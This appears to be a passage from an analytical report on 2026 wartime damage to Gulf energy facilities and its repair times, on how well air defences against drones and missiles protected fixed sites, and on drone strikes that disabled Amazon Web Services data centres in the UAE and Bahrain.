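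Saad al-Kaabi, Qatar's energy minister and head of QatarEnergy, estimated the damage at $20 billion a year in lost revenue. That is more than $1,500 for each of the 12.8 million tons of LNG that the two units used to make each year, far above the usual price. The estimate probably includes other products or assumes wartime prices. Qatar lost little of that money in 2026 because it could hardly have shipped the gas anyway, and the damage will start to reduce its sales only when the strait reopens. A source told Reuters in June that the undamaged units could reach full output within a month (gCaptain, *QatarEnergy Ready to Restart LNG Output, Reach Current Capacity in One Month*, 2026). In September al-Kaabi said that Qatar was still producing very little LNG and could resume normal operations within weeks of the strait reopening.

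The closure of Hormuz left Saudi Arabia with spare capacity at its oilfields but none on its East-West pipeline, which carries crude to the Red Sea. Aramco produced about 7.6 million barrels a day of oil and other liquids in the second quarter, against a maximum of 12 million for crude alone, so losing 600,000 barrels a day of capacity at Manifa and Khurais probably reduced its output only slightly. The pipeline had been running at its full 7 million barrels a day since late March, so the strike on a pumping station cut the flow through Saudi Arabia's main export route by 10% until crews restored it.

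### Days or years

According to Rystad's analysts, a plant that needs only surface equipment and modular parts can restart in as little as a week if contractors are already on site, but repairs may take years if crews must rebuild core process units or order equipment with long delivery times.

Pipelines and pumping stations mostly belong to the first group. They consist of pumps, motors, valves and steel pipe, which manufacturers sell in fairly standard sizes and large operators can keep in stock. Crews can cut out a burnt length of pipe and weld in another within days. Storage tanks are similar, and crews at Abqaiq patched punctured tanks in a few weeks in 2019. The Saudi ministry has not described the repairs at Manifa, but four days was hardly long enough to replace anything built to order.

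An LNG unit, or train, is a complete production line. It removes carbon dioxide, sulphur compounds and water from natural gas, then cools the gas to about −162°C, turning it into a liquid with about a six-hundredth of the volume. The cooling requires very large compressors and heat exchangers several storeys high. Few companies make this equipment, and they build it to order. QatarEnergy's repair estimate of three to five years is about as long as it takes to build a new train, which suggests that the company expects to replace much of what the missiles hit.

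Habshan also has 14 trains, although they process gas without liquefying it. If the trains were all the same size, the 15% of capacity still offline in August would equal about two of them. ADNOC Gas expects to restore that capacity in 2027, 9 to 21 months after the April fires. Qatar does not expect to have its two offline trains back before 2029.

The weapons may explain part of that difference, since missiles with heavy warheads hit Ras Laffan directly. At Habshan, the company says, the fires of 3 April started when debris fell from intercepted weapons. The incident killed one person and injured four. MEED describes missiles and drones striking the plant in three incidents, at least one of them in March, so the company's account may not be complete. If that account is right, debris alone did damage that will take most of a year or longer to repair, so what burned probably mattered as much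 as the size of the warhead.

Both sites recovered part of their capacity quickly because their trains work in parallel. ADNOC Gas also kept its domestic customers supplied from other plants in its network. Gnana (2026) reports in *Adnoc says decade-old contingency plan kept oil flowing throughout Iran war* that ADNOC, the parent company, credited heavy investment in backup facilities and years of crisis drills. This is the company's own explanation, but the supply from other plants supports it.

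A company's first estimate of its repair time may also depend on who will read it. In 2019 Aramco was about to sell shares and had reason to promise a quick recovery. Al-Kaabi gave his estimate of three to five years on 19 March, within hours of the second attack. In the same statement he said that QatarEnergy would have to declare force majeure on some long-term contracts for up to five years. Force majeure releases a supplier from its obligations when events beyond its control prevent delivery, so a long estimate protected the company. In September he spoke of up to three years, according to TradingPedia's *QatarEnergy Warns Shipping Snags Threaten LNG Roadmap* (2026), but EnterpriseAM was still reporting three to five in October. The lower figure may reflect a better assessment of the damage, or it may only be a shortened version of the original estimate.

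Other early estimates have held up fairly well. Shell, which runs the Pearl plant, expected in March that repairs to its damaged train would take about a year, and in October it was still on schedule. ADNOC Gas aimed in May to restore 80% of Habshan's capacity by the end of the year and had restored 85% by August. Neither case involved rebuilding an LNG train, so these examples only modestly support QatarEnergy's figure.

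Repairs also require equipment and crews that Rystad's Karen Satwani warned were already committed to LNG and offshore projects approved since 2023. Qatar has some advantage because contractors were already working on a large expansion at Ras Laffan. But al-Kaabi said in September that essential equipment for the expansion could not reach Qatar because of the disruption in the strait, and replacement parts for the damaged trains presumably face the same problem.

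The expansion may return Qatar's LNG output to its prewar level long before crews finish repairing the two damaged trains. Two people told Reuters that the first new train should be ready to run in November and produce LNG in the first quarter of 2027. Several more are due that year if their equipment arrives.

Kuwait's refineries fall between the two groups, and the reports on them are the hardest to reconcile. Kuwait Petroleum said the first strike on Mina Al-Ahmadi, on 19 March, caused a limited fire in one unit. After drones struck again the next day, it reported fires in several units and shut parts of the plant as a precaution. On 23 April the satellite-analysis firm Kayrros found critical units offline at Mina Abdullah, the larger of the two refineries, according to Strategic Energy Map. In June a Kuwait Petroleum manager said refinery output could return to normal in two to three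 weeks, Telegraph India's *Kuwait Petroleum Corporation* reported. The South Korean contractor Samsung E&A was still doing repairs on 25 August.

In October the company's chief executive said that all of Kuwait's refineries were working and that only shipping limited them. He may well have been right, since refineries can run with some units out of service. But nobody has published how much crude each plant was processing, so his statement is the only evidence that they had recovered.

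### Saudi Arabia in 2019 and 2026

Saudi Arabia recovered in about four days in April 2026, compared with eleven in 2019, but it had much less to repair. The 2019 attack cut production by nearly ten times the capacity lost in spring 2026. Abqaiq, which accounted for most of the 2019 loss, was not on the ministry's list of damaged sites, so it is still unclear from the war whether Aramco could now repair Abqaiq faster.

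Khurais is the only site on the 2026 list that the 2019 attack also hit, and its repair was slow both times. The March 2026 strike cut its capacity by about a fifth. By 12 April, Manifa and the pipeline were back, but the ministry had not announced Khurais's return. In November, Aramco's chief executive, Amin Nasser, said the company could raise production to its full 12 million barrels a day if required, according to Gulf News' *Aramco Q3 profit rises 9% as refining margins soar* (2026). That implies Khurais is working again, though the inference relies on Aramco's own statement.

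The Houthis hit the pipeline harder in September. Saudi authorities shut it on the 11th after a drone strike, and satellite images showed damage to three of its 11 pumping stations. Pumping restarted on the 22nd at lower capacity. At full capacity, the eleven-day stop would have held back 77 million barrels, about three times the production Saudi Arabia lost in 2019, but the actual loss was clearly much smaller. September was Aramco's strongest month since the war began, according to EnterpriseAM's *Aramco rides an oil shock it is still fighting* (2026), and tanker-tracking data put Saudi exports in October at their pre-war level of about 7 million barrels a day.

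Aramco managed this mainly because it had more than one export route. It loaded more oil at its Gulf terminals, transferred cargoes between ships near Oman and used the pipeline again as soon as it could. The extra loading in the Gulf depended on the US Navy's escorts through Hormuz, which began before September, so part of the recovery was outside Aramco's control.

Nasser told the television channel Al Arabiya Business that Aramco could carry out emergency repairs about six times faster than its competitors, and that its local suppliers had delivered essential equipment and materials. The claim appears in ABC Color's *Aramco se felicita por "excelentes" resultados pese a "interrupciones sin precedentes"* (2026) and in the Saudi newspaper Okaz's *نتائجها قوية.. الناصر* (2026). Neither names the competitors or the repairs being compared, so the factor of six has no visible basis. The supplier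 network seems to be an improvement on 2019, when accounts of the repair hardly mentioned spare parts and credited engineers from abroad. Aramco did repair the pumps on its pipeline much faster than Qatar or Kuwait repaired the process units at their plants, but these are different kinds of repair.

Aramco's storage abroad has changed less. Okaz's list of the countries where Aramco stores oil matches the 2019 list, except that South Korea has replaced the Emirates. Nasser was still looking for more space, especially in Asia.

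Aramco still depends on the East-West pipeline, which drones struck in 2019 and attackers have hit twice more in one year. Nasser said in November that Aramco had begun preliminary engineering to raise the line's capacity from 7 million to 10 million barrels a day, according to Arab News' *Aramco’s Q3 profit jumps 34.5% to $36.3bn* (2026). He said the company was also considering other routes but had made no final investment decision. A larger pipeline would give Aramco the spare capacity it lacked in April, when a single strike cut its exports to the Red Sea. But if Aramco then filled it, even more of the kingdom's oil would depend on one line.

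## How well air defences protected fixed sites, 2022 to 2026

The United Arab Emirates says it intercepted 94% of the drones it detected in the first eleven days of Iran's attacks in 2026. Russia's defence minister claimed 97% against Ukraine's drones in December 2025. Yet fires stopped the Habshan gas complex in April, and by late November Russia was refining about half its usual amount of oil. This is partly because governments count interceptions generously, but mostly because a few per cent of several thousand drones can set a lot of plants on fire, especially when many arrive at one plant together.

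### The layers around a plant

Air defence around a plant works in layers, each dealing with whatever the previous one missed. Every layer depends on detecting the attack in time. Radar has the longest range, but low-flying drones stay hidden below its horizon until they are close. Microphones can pick up drone engines that radar has missed, and thermal cameras help crews confirm what they are looking at.

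Jamming is usually the cheapest way to stop a drone, since each use costs little more than the electricity. Gazeta.Ru's *«Газета.Ru» перечислила придуманные в России средства защиты НПЗ от дронов*, a survey of the equipment on offer to Russian refineries, describes sensors that find the drone and its radio frequency, and transmitters that then drown out its control signal or feed it false navigation data so that it flies off course. Jamming works only on drones that depend on such signals. The partisan group Atesh claimed in March 2024 that some refineries already had jammers when drones hit them, according to LB.ua's *Росія захищатиме свої НПЗ від українських дронів* (2024).

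Guns come next in price, because each burst costs only ammunition. The Russian state company Rostec sells one called Citadel, whose 30 mm shells explode near the drone. Guns have a short range, so each protects little beyond the plant it stands beside. Short-range missiles reach further. Russia uses the Pantsir, which combines missiles with guns, and the Tor-M2, which Gazeta.Ru credits with a better than 95% chance of a kill per missile, presumably the maker's figure. Britain sent Kuwait its Rapid Sentry system in March 2026, as Barton (2026) reported in *Iran conflict 2026* for the defence publisher Janes.

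Interceptor drones are small, fast drones that ram an incoming drone or explode beside it, so each attempt uses up one interceptor. Ukraine developed them because missiles were too scarce and expensive to use against hundreds of Shaheds a night. It now has about 50 models, according to razomua.media's *27,000 drones in winter — and 90% shot down*. The National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Results of Ukraine’s Defense Industry in 2025* (2026) reports an eightfold rise in production capacity.

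Fighter jets can shoot down drones and cruise missiles long before they reach a plant. Each interception costs the price of an air-to-air missile or some cannon shells, plus the flight. The Emirates used fighters this way in March 2026. Ukraine's air force flew about 200 fighter-cover sorties in November 2025, according to ArmyInform's *“Kinzhal”, “Iskander” and thousands of drones* (2025).

Defending against ballistic missiles requires specialised interceptors. The Emirates rely on the American Patriot and THAAD systems and the South Korean M-SAM II. One Patriot PAC-3 interceptor costs $3.7 million, about as much as a hundred Shaheds.

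Nets and screens are the last layer of defence. They can make a warhead explode a few metres from a tank instead of against it, but they don't intercept anything in flight. They cost nothing to use until something hits them.

### Russia's 97%

Andrei Belousov, Russia's defence minister, told his ministry's board on 17 December 2025 that air defence was 97% effective on average. In a German translation of the speech, *Kollegiumssitzung des VM, 17.12.2025* (2026), he also says that Ukraine launched about 1,500 long-range drones a month at the start of the year and 3,700 by the end of it. The best known figure on the other side is an estimate that only about a tenth of Ukraine's FP-1 drones reach their targets. Aris (2026) repeats it in *Russia’s oil sector bruised but not broken by Ukraine's drone strikes* without saying who made it.

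The number of refinery fires is consistent with the minister's claim. If 3% of 3,700 drones a month got through, that would be 111, or between three and four a day. At one or two hits each, the 14 attacks on refineries in the busiest months of 2025 would account for at most 28 of these, leaving at least 83 for depots, ports and factories.

It is harder to square 97% with the FP-1 estimate. Suppose 10% of FP-1s arrive and Russia stops every other drone. Then

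leakage = 10% × the FP-1's share of all drones launched

and leakage stays at 3% only if no more than 30% of the drones are FP-1s. That would be about 1,100 a month, or 37 a day. By June 2026 the manufacturer was building about 100 a day. The two figures are half a year apart, so Ukraine may have launched fewer FP-1s in 2025, or more of them may have got through by the following summer.

Definitions explain some of the remaining difference. A drone that runs out of fuel or loses its way fails to arrive without being intercepted. A 10% arrival rate therefore means that Russia intercepted at most 90% of FP-1s, unless its ministry counts crashes as interceptions. If wreckage from a downed drone starts a fire, as may have happened at Syzran in March 2025, the defender can also record an interception while the attacker records a hit.

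In his speech, Belousov also put the effectiveness of Russia's precision strikes at about 60%, an order of magnitude above that of Ukraine's strikes on Russia. Taken literally, that makes about 6% of Ukrainian strikes effective, twice the 3% that a 97% interception rate would let through. He was probably speaking loosely, but he also claimed that Russia had taken 6,000 square kilometres of Ukraine in 2025, while the Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, December 17, 2025* (2025) put the area at about 4,700.

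The ministry's daily counts are inconclusive. They added up to 4,379 long-range drones shot down in December 2025, according to the ABC News report *Russia downs 4,300 Ukrainian drones in December, setting new record, Moscow claims* (Brennan, 2026). ABC could not verify the figures and noted that both sides may exaggerate. The Institute for the Study of War found discrepancies in the ministry's statements about a single night at the end of that month (*Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, December 30, 2025*, 2025).

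Ukraine publishes more detail about its own defences, and the interception rate depends on whether decoys are counted. Russia launched 5,131 drones at Ukraine in December 2025. Ukraine stopped 81% of them and missed 987, according to the Konrad Adenauer Foundation, a German political foundation that evaluates the Ukrainian air force's reports. But only 3,065 were strike drones and the rest were decoys, according to *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* (Anokhin, 2026). If all 987 that got through were strike drones, Ukraine stopped only 68% of the drones that could do serious damage. If strike drones and decoys got through at the same rate, Ukraine stopped 81% of each.

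Monthly totals of "targets destroyed" are an even looser measure. ArmyInform's total for November 2025 was 9,707, but fewer than a third of these were Shahed-type attack drones. Most were reconnaissance drones and drones "of other types", and shooting those down is little evidence of how well Ukraine protects a power station.

My best estimate from the Russian evidence is that 3% to 10% of drones got through in late 2025, and a larger share by the following summer. Russia shot down 200 drones in mid-June 2026, in what Aris calls the biggest drone assault of the war, and another 200 reportedly got through. The second number looks high, since only about five drones reportedly hit the main target, the Moscow refinery, in that week's attack. The refinery still burned, six months after Belousov had held up Moscow's air defences as the model for other regions.

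### Nets, turrets and hired guards

Russia has too many plants to put a strong defence around each one. British intelligence thought so as early as March 2024, and Vakulenko warned in 2025 that some drones would always get through if defences were spread too thin. Ukraine also attacks the defences, and claims to have struck 128 Russian air-defence and radar systems in December 2025 alone, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Historic high* (2026).

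Refineries therefore began to protect themselves. In early 2024, according to Atesh, managers had orders to buy jammers, and staff were stacking sandbags around tanks and switching off the lights at night. Several refineries had nets and cages by November 2025, according to Chatham House's *Ukraine’s best defence against Putin’s energy war is more attacks* (2025). The more elaborate structures are frames of ordinary scaffolding, which needs no complicated permits. A net on the outside sets off the warhead, and armoured mats behind it catch the fragments.

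Most of the evidence that nets work comes from their suppliers. One supplier told the news agency TASS that drones had hit its structure at a refinery twice and that the tank inside survived. Vakulenko, who has no commercial interest in nets, notes that such coverings look comical to some people but have proved effective at the front.

Drones still hit a Russian refinery every three days on average between January and August 2026, and by the end of August only five large refineries had not been hit. Newsbomb's *Αφού έχασε το 20% της παραγωγής βενζίνης, η Ρωσία καμουφλάρει με δίχτυα* attributes both figures to the International Energy Agency. Nets are meant to reduce the damage from each hit, which these figures don't measure. But refineries were losing more capacity per attack by November than a year earlier, so the nets did not keep up with the drones.

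In May 2026 the Russian government allowed companies to buy weapons, including interceptor drones, machine-gun mounts and artillery. It also gave itself the power to take control of critical sites whose owners fail to protect them. Surgut airport planned to spend 909,000 roubles (about $11,000) on a remote-controlled turret with two twin machine guns and a thermal camera, according to UA.News' *Russian companies are purchasing machine-gun turrets to defend against Ukrainian drones*. The port of Ust-Luga sought three turrets at about $37,000 each. A reusable turret costs about as much as one Shahed drone.

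Other companies rent air-defence systems from the defence ministry, with instructors and technicians, or hire defence engineers to build cheaper copies of foreign equipment. Fakti.bg's *Russian business builds its own defense against Ukrainian drones*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, also describes job advertisements for guards to watch for drones and shoot them down, paid about $3,000 a month in the Moscow region. Twenty such guards would cost about 58 million roubles a year. Insurers put the average loss from one attack on a refinery at several hundred million roubles, so the guards would pay for themselves if they prevented one attack every few years.

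Estimates of how much Russian companies spend on drone defence vary widely. TASS reported that commercial enterprises spent more than 440 million roubles on anti-drone systems in the first half of 2026, almost seven times as much as a year earlier. Novaya Gazeta Europe found over 3 billion roubles in procurement records for the grid company Rosseti alone, 1.7 billion for Moscow's water utility and 1.3 billion for the power company Inter RAO, according to UA.News' *Russian businesses are spending billions of rubles to defend against Ukrainian drones*. TASS may have left out state-controlled companies like Rosseti, and the procurement records include nets and rifles and probably cover a longer period. Even the larger figures are far below the 100 billion roubles of direct damage that brokers estimated for 2025.

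### The Emirates' count

The Emirati defence ministry published running totals throughout the spring of 2026. The 10 March total, carried by Aletihad (2026), is the most useful because it breaks down outcomes by type of weapon. The table shows it alongside Ukraine's interception rates for December 2025, which Unmanned Airspace's *Ukraine's “counter-UAS interception rate fell from 84% in November to 81%* quotes from the Konrad Adenauer Foundation's monitor.

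| Weapon | Detected by the UAE, 28 February to 10 March | Destroyed | Fell in the sea | Came down in the UAE | UAE interception rate | Ukraine, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drones | 1,475 | 1,385 | – | 90 | 94% | 81% |
| Cruise missiles | 8 | 8 | – | 0 | 100% | 85% |
| Ballistic missiles | 262 | 241 | 19 | 2 | 92% | about 25% |

The 92% figure understates the Emirates' record against ballistic missiles, because it counts against them 19 that fell in the sea, which did no harm on land and which the defenders may have chosen to ignore. They destroyed 241 of the other 243. Ukraine's record is far worse, probably mostly because of equipment. The Emirates are a small, rich country with three kinds of missile defence, while Ukraine has to cover seven times as much territory with a few Patriot batteries.

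These are still one government's figures about its own performance, and outside analysts have added little. Janes reported the ministry's numbers, and the Institute for the Study of War's *Iranian Ballistic Missiles, Cruise Missiles, and Drones* (2026) charted how many weapons Iran launched, not how many the Emirates stopped.

After mid-March the counts became less informative. By 31 March the ministry was giving only the number of weapons its defences had "engaged", not the number they had stopped. On 6 April the total was 519 ballistic missiles, 26 cruise missiles and 2,210 drones, according to Aletihad's *UAE air defences successfully intercept 12 ballistic missiles, 2 cruise missiles* (2026). An attack on 4 May added 19, according to Emarat Al Youm's *الدفاعات الجوية الإماراتية تعاملت مع 12 صاروخاً باليستياً و3 صواريخ جوالة* (2026), which brings the sum to about 2,800.

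In September, however, the presidential adviser Anwar Gargash said that Iran had fired 3,300 missiles and drones at the UAE, according to Khaleej Times' *Iran launched 3,300 missiles, drones at UAE; most targeted civilian sites* (2026). The later attacks in July and August look too small to account for the extra 500. If no battery engaged those 500, about 15% of the total went unopposed, but Gargash may just as well have rounded up or included weapons that fell far short.

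On 3 March a spokesman for the UAE defence ministry said that falling debris had caused most of the damage and injuries, according to Fakti.bg's *UAE registers 186 ballistic missiles and 8 cruise missiles fired at country*. A day or two earlier, the ministry had attributed the deaths and injuries to the 35 drones that had fallen inside the country by then, according to *UAE intercepts 165 ballistic missiles, 541 drones*. The earlier account deserves some weight, because a defence ministry would rather report debris than hits. Debris can still do serious harm, as it did at Habshan by the owner's account, so an interception directly overhead protects a plant much less well than one 50 km away.

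On the fourth day of the war, the spokesman also said that the Emirates had enough interceptors for "extended periods", but he gave no numbers. The defences were still destroying ballistic missiles on 6 April, which supports his claim. But Iran fired far fewer missiles after the first days. It launched 137 ballistic missiles at the Emirates on 28 February and only about ten on 17 March, and Binnie (2026), in *Iran conflict 2026*, noted that the daily number had been roughly steady since the third day. At the first day's rate, Iran would have fired about 5,200 by 6 April, ten times as many as it did. The Institute for the Study of War attributes the decline to American and Israeli strikes on Iran, so the Emirates' good record is partly due to those strikes.

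### Twenty drones at one site

Suppose 20 drones come at one plant and the defence stops each with the same probability r, regardless of what happens to the others. The chance that none gets through is r multiplied by itself 20 times:

chance of no hit = r²⁰

| Interception rate | Chance of no hit from 20 drones | Average number of hits |
|---|---|---|
| 81% | 1.5% | 3.8 |
| 90% | 12% | 2.0 |
| 95% | 36% | 1.0 |
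| 97% | 54% | 0.6 |
| 99% | 82% | 0.2 |

A defender who wants a 90% chance of no hit would have to stop 99.5% of the drones. If the same raid comes once a month for a year, a defence that stops 97% of drones has less than one chance in a thousand of preventing every hit, and one that stops 99% has about a 9% chance. High interception rates still matter, since a 99% defence lets through a tenth as many drones as a 90% defence. But no published rate is high enough for an owner under regular attack to plan on never being hit.

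Defenders achieve high interception rates by layering their defences. A first layer that stops 90% of incoming weapons and a second that stops 70% of the remainder together stop 97%, provided the second does not fail for the same reasons as the first.

That condition often fails, and so does the assumption that each drone's chance of getting through is independent of the others'. Batteries around a plant may share a radar, a power supply and a chain of command, and they operate in the same weather. Each battery can engage only a few targets at a time and has limited ammunition, so the twentieth drone in a raid may face a weaker defence than the first. At Abqaiq in 2019, the air defences failed completely.

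For the same average interception rate, shared failures make nights without a hit more likely but concentrate the hits on fewer nights. A defence that stops 99% of drones on nine nights out of ten and 79% on the tenth, when something is wrong, stops 97% on average. Facing 20 drones a night, it has a 74% chance of a night without a hit, compared with the 54% in the table. The average number of hits is the same 0.6 a night, but most of them come on the bad nights, about four at a time. Whether this is worse for the owner depends on spare capacity. A plant with one spare unit can absorb a single hit every few weeks far more easily than four at once.

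The Emirati figures suggest that drones do get through in clusters. Al Amir, in *UAE intercepts 12 Iranian missiles, 17 drones in today's attack*, reports that one of 18 drones came down in the country on 9 March. Subtracting that day's running totals from the next day's gives 35 new drones on 10 March, of which nine came down. If each drone had an independent 6% chance of getting through, the chance of a day that bad would be about 1 in 5,000. The ministry may have been correcting earlier counts, which would explain some of the increase.

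A national rate is also a poor guide to how well any particular site is protected. Suppose that 3,600 of a month's 3,700 drones head for well-defended areas, where the defence stops 99% of them. The other 100 fly at a refinery with a few machine guns, which stop 25. In all, 111 drones get through, so the national rate is 97%, the minister's figure, while the refinery's is 25%. National totals also include drones that defenders shot down near the border and that would never have reached a plant. An owner would need the record of attacks on its own site, or on similar sites with similar defences, and governments rarely publish that.

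### What a shot is worth

Cost is usually thought to favour the attacker. The 1,475 drones Iran launched in the first eleven days cost it perhaps $52 million, at $35,000 each. Firing one Patriot interceptor at each would have cost the Emirates $5.5 billion, so an attacker could bankrupt a defender by launching cheap drones. This is a good reason to use jets, guns and interceptor drones against Shaheds, as the Emirates and Ukraine do. The cost gap is smaller for ballistic missiles, because Iran pays more for each one.

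The price of the drone is the wrong thing to compare with the price of the interceptor, though, if the question is whether to fire. What matters then is the damage that the shot prevents. It is worth firing if

price of the interceptor < chance that it prevents the damage × cost of the damage

Direct damage from attacks on Russian energy facilities in 2025 averaged about $11 million. A $3.7 million Patriot interceptor is worth firing if it has at least a one-in-three chance of preventing that damage. An interceptor drone, assumed to cost $5,000, would be worth firing at odds of one in 2,000. QatarEnergy says it lost $20 billion a year in revenue at Ras Laffan, and preventing even a hundredth of that loss would have justified the cost of more than fifty Patriot interceptors.

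Shooting down a drone often prevents no damage. About 40% of the drones that Russia sent at Ukraine in December 2025 were decoys, and some of the rest would have missed or fallen in a field. Crews often cannot tell in advance which drones would do damage, so a Patriot interceptor may not be worth firing at a lone drone, even when a refinery lies on its path.

Interceptors cannot be replaced overnight, even with unlimited money, so firing one today may leave a launcher empty when a missile hits a power station next week. Comparing the damage a shot prevents with its price tells a commander whether to fire only while stocks last. In a long war, the argument that cheap drones favour the attacker applies again, because the side that runs out of weapons first loses the exchange even if each of its shots was worthwhile.

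Russian companies can now at least buy guns. Elsewhere, aviation law generally forbids private owners to jam or shoot down drones without official permission, as Chris Stokel-Walker (2026) points out in a Scientific American article on protecting data centres. Without that permission, an operator can install screens, nets and detection sensors, but must rely on the government for armed defence.

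## March 2026 onward: Amazon's data centres in the UAE and Bahrain

Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates on 1 March 2026, the second day of the war. By the next day, another drone had damaged a third data centre, in Bahrain, by coming down near it. Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud division, at first expected to restore connections within hours. In September it told customers that it could not recover some of their data in both countries, and gave no reopening date for either region.

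Most public information about the damage comes from the AWS status page, because Amazon declined to answer questions outside it, according to The Stack. On the Sunday of the attack, the company wrote there that "objects" had hit one of its UAE data centres, causing sparks and a fire. It named drones as the cause nearly 36 hours after it first reported the disruption. By then it counted three damaged sites, two of them "directly struck", according to w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes* (2026). The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, called this the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud provider, one of the few companies that run computing for much of the world, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*.

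### Fire, a power cut and water

The impact started a fire, and the authorities cut power to two groups of Amazon data centres, according to *Amazon's AWS reports outage after UAE data centre struck by 'objects'*, a Reuters report on iTnews. Backup batteries and generators don't help when firefighters need every circuit in the building switched off. The power cut therefore stopped servers that neither the drones nor the fire had reached, much as the emergency shutdown at Abqaiq stopped undamaged towers.

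AWS wrote that "fire suppression activities" had caused water damage in some cases. The water could have come from sprinklers or firefighters' hoses. Water ruins electronics far more easily than it ruins a steel tank, and soot and damp can corrode circuit boards that still look intact. Amazon has not published how many servers got wet or burned.

The damage in Bahrain looked lighter. The nearby explosion caused a local power problem that took one availability zone offline, Tom's Hardware reported.

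### Two zones out of three

The AWS region in the UAE has three availability zones, az1, az2 and az3. The strikes impaired az2 and az3 at the same time. Az1 kept operating, although some services there were impaired because they depended on the other two zones.

Many cloud databases keep three copies of each record, one in each zone, and accept a change only when at least two copies have confirmed it. This rule prevents disconnected parts of a network from recording different balances for the same bank account. If one zone fails, the other two can still confirm changes. If two fail, the last zone has a nearly complete copy of the data but cannot safely accept changes, so the service stops or becomes read-only until engineers intervene.

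Computing capacity is a separate limit. If customers spread their work evenly, the surviving zones can take all of it only if

share of capacity in normal use ≤ (zones − zones lost) ÷ zones

An operator with three zones that plans for losing one can use up to 67% of its servers in normal operation. Planning for the loss of two would cut that to 33%, and few customers would want to pay for so much idle capacity. Amazon has not published how busy the UAE region was, but az1 was very unlikely to have room for all the region's customers.

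Planning for the loss of one zone is sensible when zones fail for unrelated reasons. If each of the three zones had a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing on any given day, two would fail on the same day about once in 900 years. This calculation doesn't apply when an attacker can reach all three zones in one night. In Bahrain, the damage also spread to a second zone, and AWS wrote in its September notice that the damage "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand".

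Paying to run systems in two UAE zones helped some customers, but not those using az2 and az3, one of the three possible pairs.

### Which services stopped

At least 25 AWS services were down and another 34 degraded when w.media checked on 3 March. They included the basic services that customers build on, such as virtual machines, file storage and databases. The ride-hailing and delivery company Careem, the payments firms Hubpay and Alaan, and several large UAE banks reported disruptions. Careem and the investment app Sarwa were partly back online that day, according to B1 TV's *Aplicațiile și serviciile digitale din Emirate, blocate după atacuri*.

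Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank's mobile app and call centre stopped working on 2 March, but customers could still use its website and cash machines and make transfers (Khan, 2026, *Phone banking and digital apps of some UAE banks disrupted*). The app came back after 48 hours (Nagraj, 2026, *UAE banks and financial companies 'operating normally', Central Bank says*). Customers of First Abu Dhabi Bank, Emirates NBD and Emirates Islamic also had trouble. On 5 March the central bank's governor said that the country's banks were operating normally, which was probably close to the truth by then.

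None of these banks publicly blamed Amazon. Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank cited only a "region-wide IT disruption", and neither Khan nor Nagraj could establish the cause. But a person with direct knowledge told Reuters that the AWS outage had affected financial institutions, and Startmag names three of the four banks as AWS customers. The outage very likely caused the banks' disruptions. If so, the bank recovered in two days without waiting for building repairs, presumably by restarting its systems on other machines.

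### Moving the data out

AWS urged customers to restore their systems from remote backups in other regions, "ideally in Europe", 404 Media reported. FXStreet's *Amazon stock sinks after Iran damages three Middle East data centers* reports that a later notice added American and Asia-Pacific regions as options and told customers to consider their own "latency and data residency requirements".

Latency, the delay while signals travel, was the smaller of these obstacles. Frankfurt is about 4,800 km from Dubai, so a round trip through optical fibre takes at least 50 milliseconds, which someone checking a bank balance would hardly notice.

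UAE data-residency rules normally require banks to store and process sensitive information inside the country, so a bank that had followed them might have had no usable copy in Europe. The central bank relaxed the rules after the strikes. By 10 March it had issued short-term certificates allowing banks to move some data abroad, according to Semafor's *UAE banks move data abroad following Iran strikes* (2026), which found no similar step elsewhere in the Gulf. Bank executives told Unlock Blockchain that the regulator was approving foreign backup sites case by case and had not changed its policy permanently. Two of them said financial institutions had previously asked for such permission as a precaution.

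It's hard to tell how much harm the rules did. The best-documented outage ended on 4 March, before anyone reported the exemption, and banks could have kept a second copy inside the UAE with Microsoft, Google or Oracle. Permission to move data abroad doesn't help much if the only copy is in a building without power, so the rules probably did most of their damage before the war, by discouraging banks from keeping backups outside the range of Iranian weapons.

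The strikes have changed what customers ask for. Cormac Watters, an Oracle executive, told The National in October that customers now discuss a "digital embassy", in which a government or company moves its data to another country but keeps legal control of it, as a state does over its embassy. Banks would still need their regulators' approval, according to The National's *Oracle opening more data centres in UAE and Saudi Arabia* (2026).

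### From "several hours" to 2027

Amazon's forecasts of how long recovery would take quickly grew longer. The table gives dates in Gulf time. Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported the third forecast. The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers* (a Reuters story) and Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026) cover the rest of the year.

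| Date in 2026 | Amazon's account | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Restoring connections to the first UAE zone will take "several hours" | 404 Media |
| 2 March | Recovery will take "at least a day" | iTnews |
| 3 March | Recovery will be "prolonged" | Bloomberg |
| April | A second Bahrain zone fails and the whole region goes offline | The Times of Israel |
| 15 September, UAE | Data held only in az2 is beyond recovery; work continues on az1 and az3; next update "in the coming months" | Help Net Security |
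| 15 September, Bahrain | Data held only in this region is beyond recovery; next update in early 2027 | Help Net Security |

The two notices of 15 September are the latest known from Amazon, and they were its first public word on the subject since April, according to The Free Press Journal's *Amazon Says Some Data From Iran-Damaged AWS Facilities In Bahrain & UAE*. The affected sites were still largely offline then. Amazon said it was "working on replacing the affected infrastructure" in the UAE. In late October The National wrote that the company had struggled to repair the sites.

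The UAE notice also listed az1 as affected, although it had been working normally on 3 March. Amazon has not publicly explained why. The zone's links to the other two may still have been causing problems, or something may have happened to it after March.

The amount of data lost is also unknown. In the UAE, customers lost whatever they kept only in az2. In Bahrain, they lost everything that existed only in that region, which must include some data they had copied across several zones. Most customers avoided the Bahrain loss because they had already moved. AWS began advising them to leave after the first zone failed in March, about a month before the region went offline, whereas customers whose only copy was in az2 had no warning.

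Oil companies did not face this problem, because barrels of the same grade are interchangeable. Aramco could replace oil that burned at Abqaiq with oil from tanks in Egypt or Japan. A company can replace lost records only if someone copied them before they were destroyed.

### Why it is slower than Abqaiq

Aramco restarted Abqaiq two days after the 2019 attack and had restored its previous oil output after eleven days. Amazon customers who moved to other regions were also soon working again, some within days, much as Aramco had pumped more oil from undamaged fields. But Amazon's damaged zones were still mostly idle after six months.

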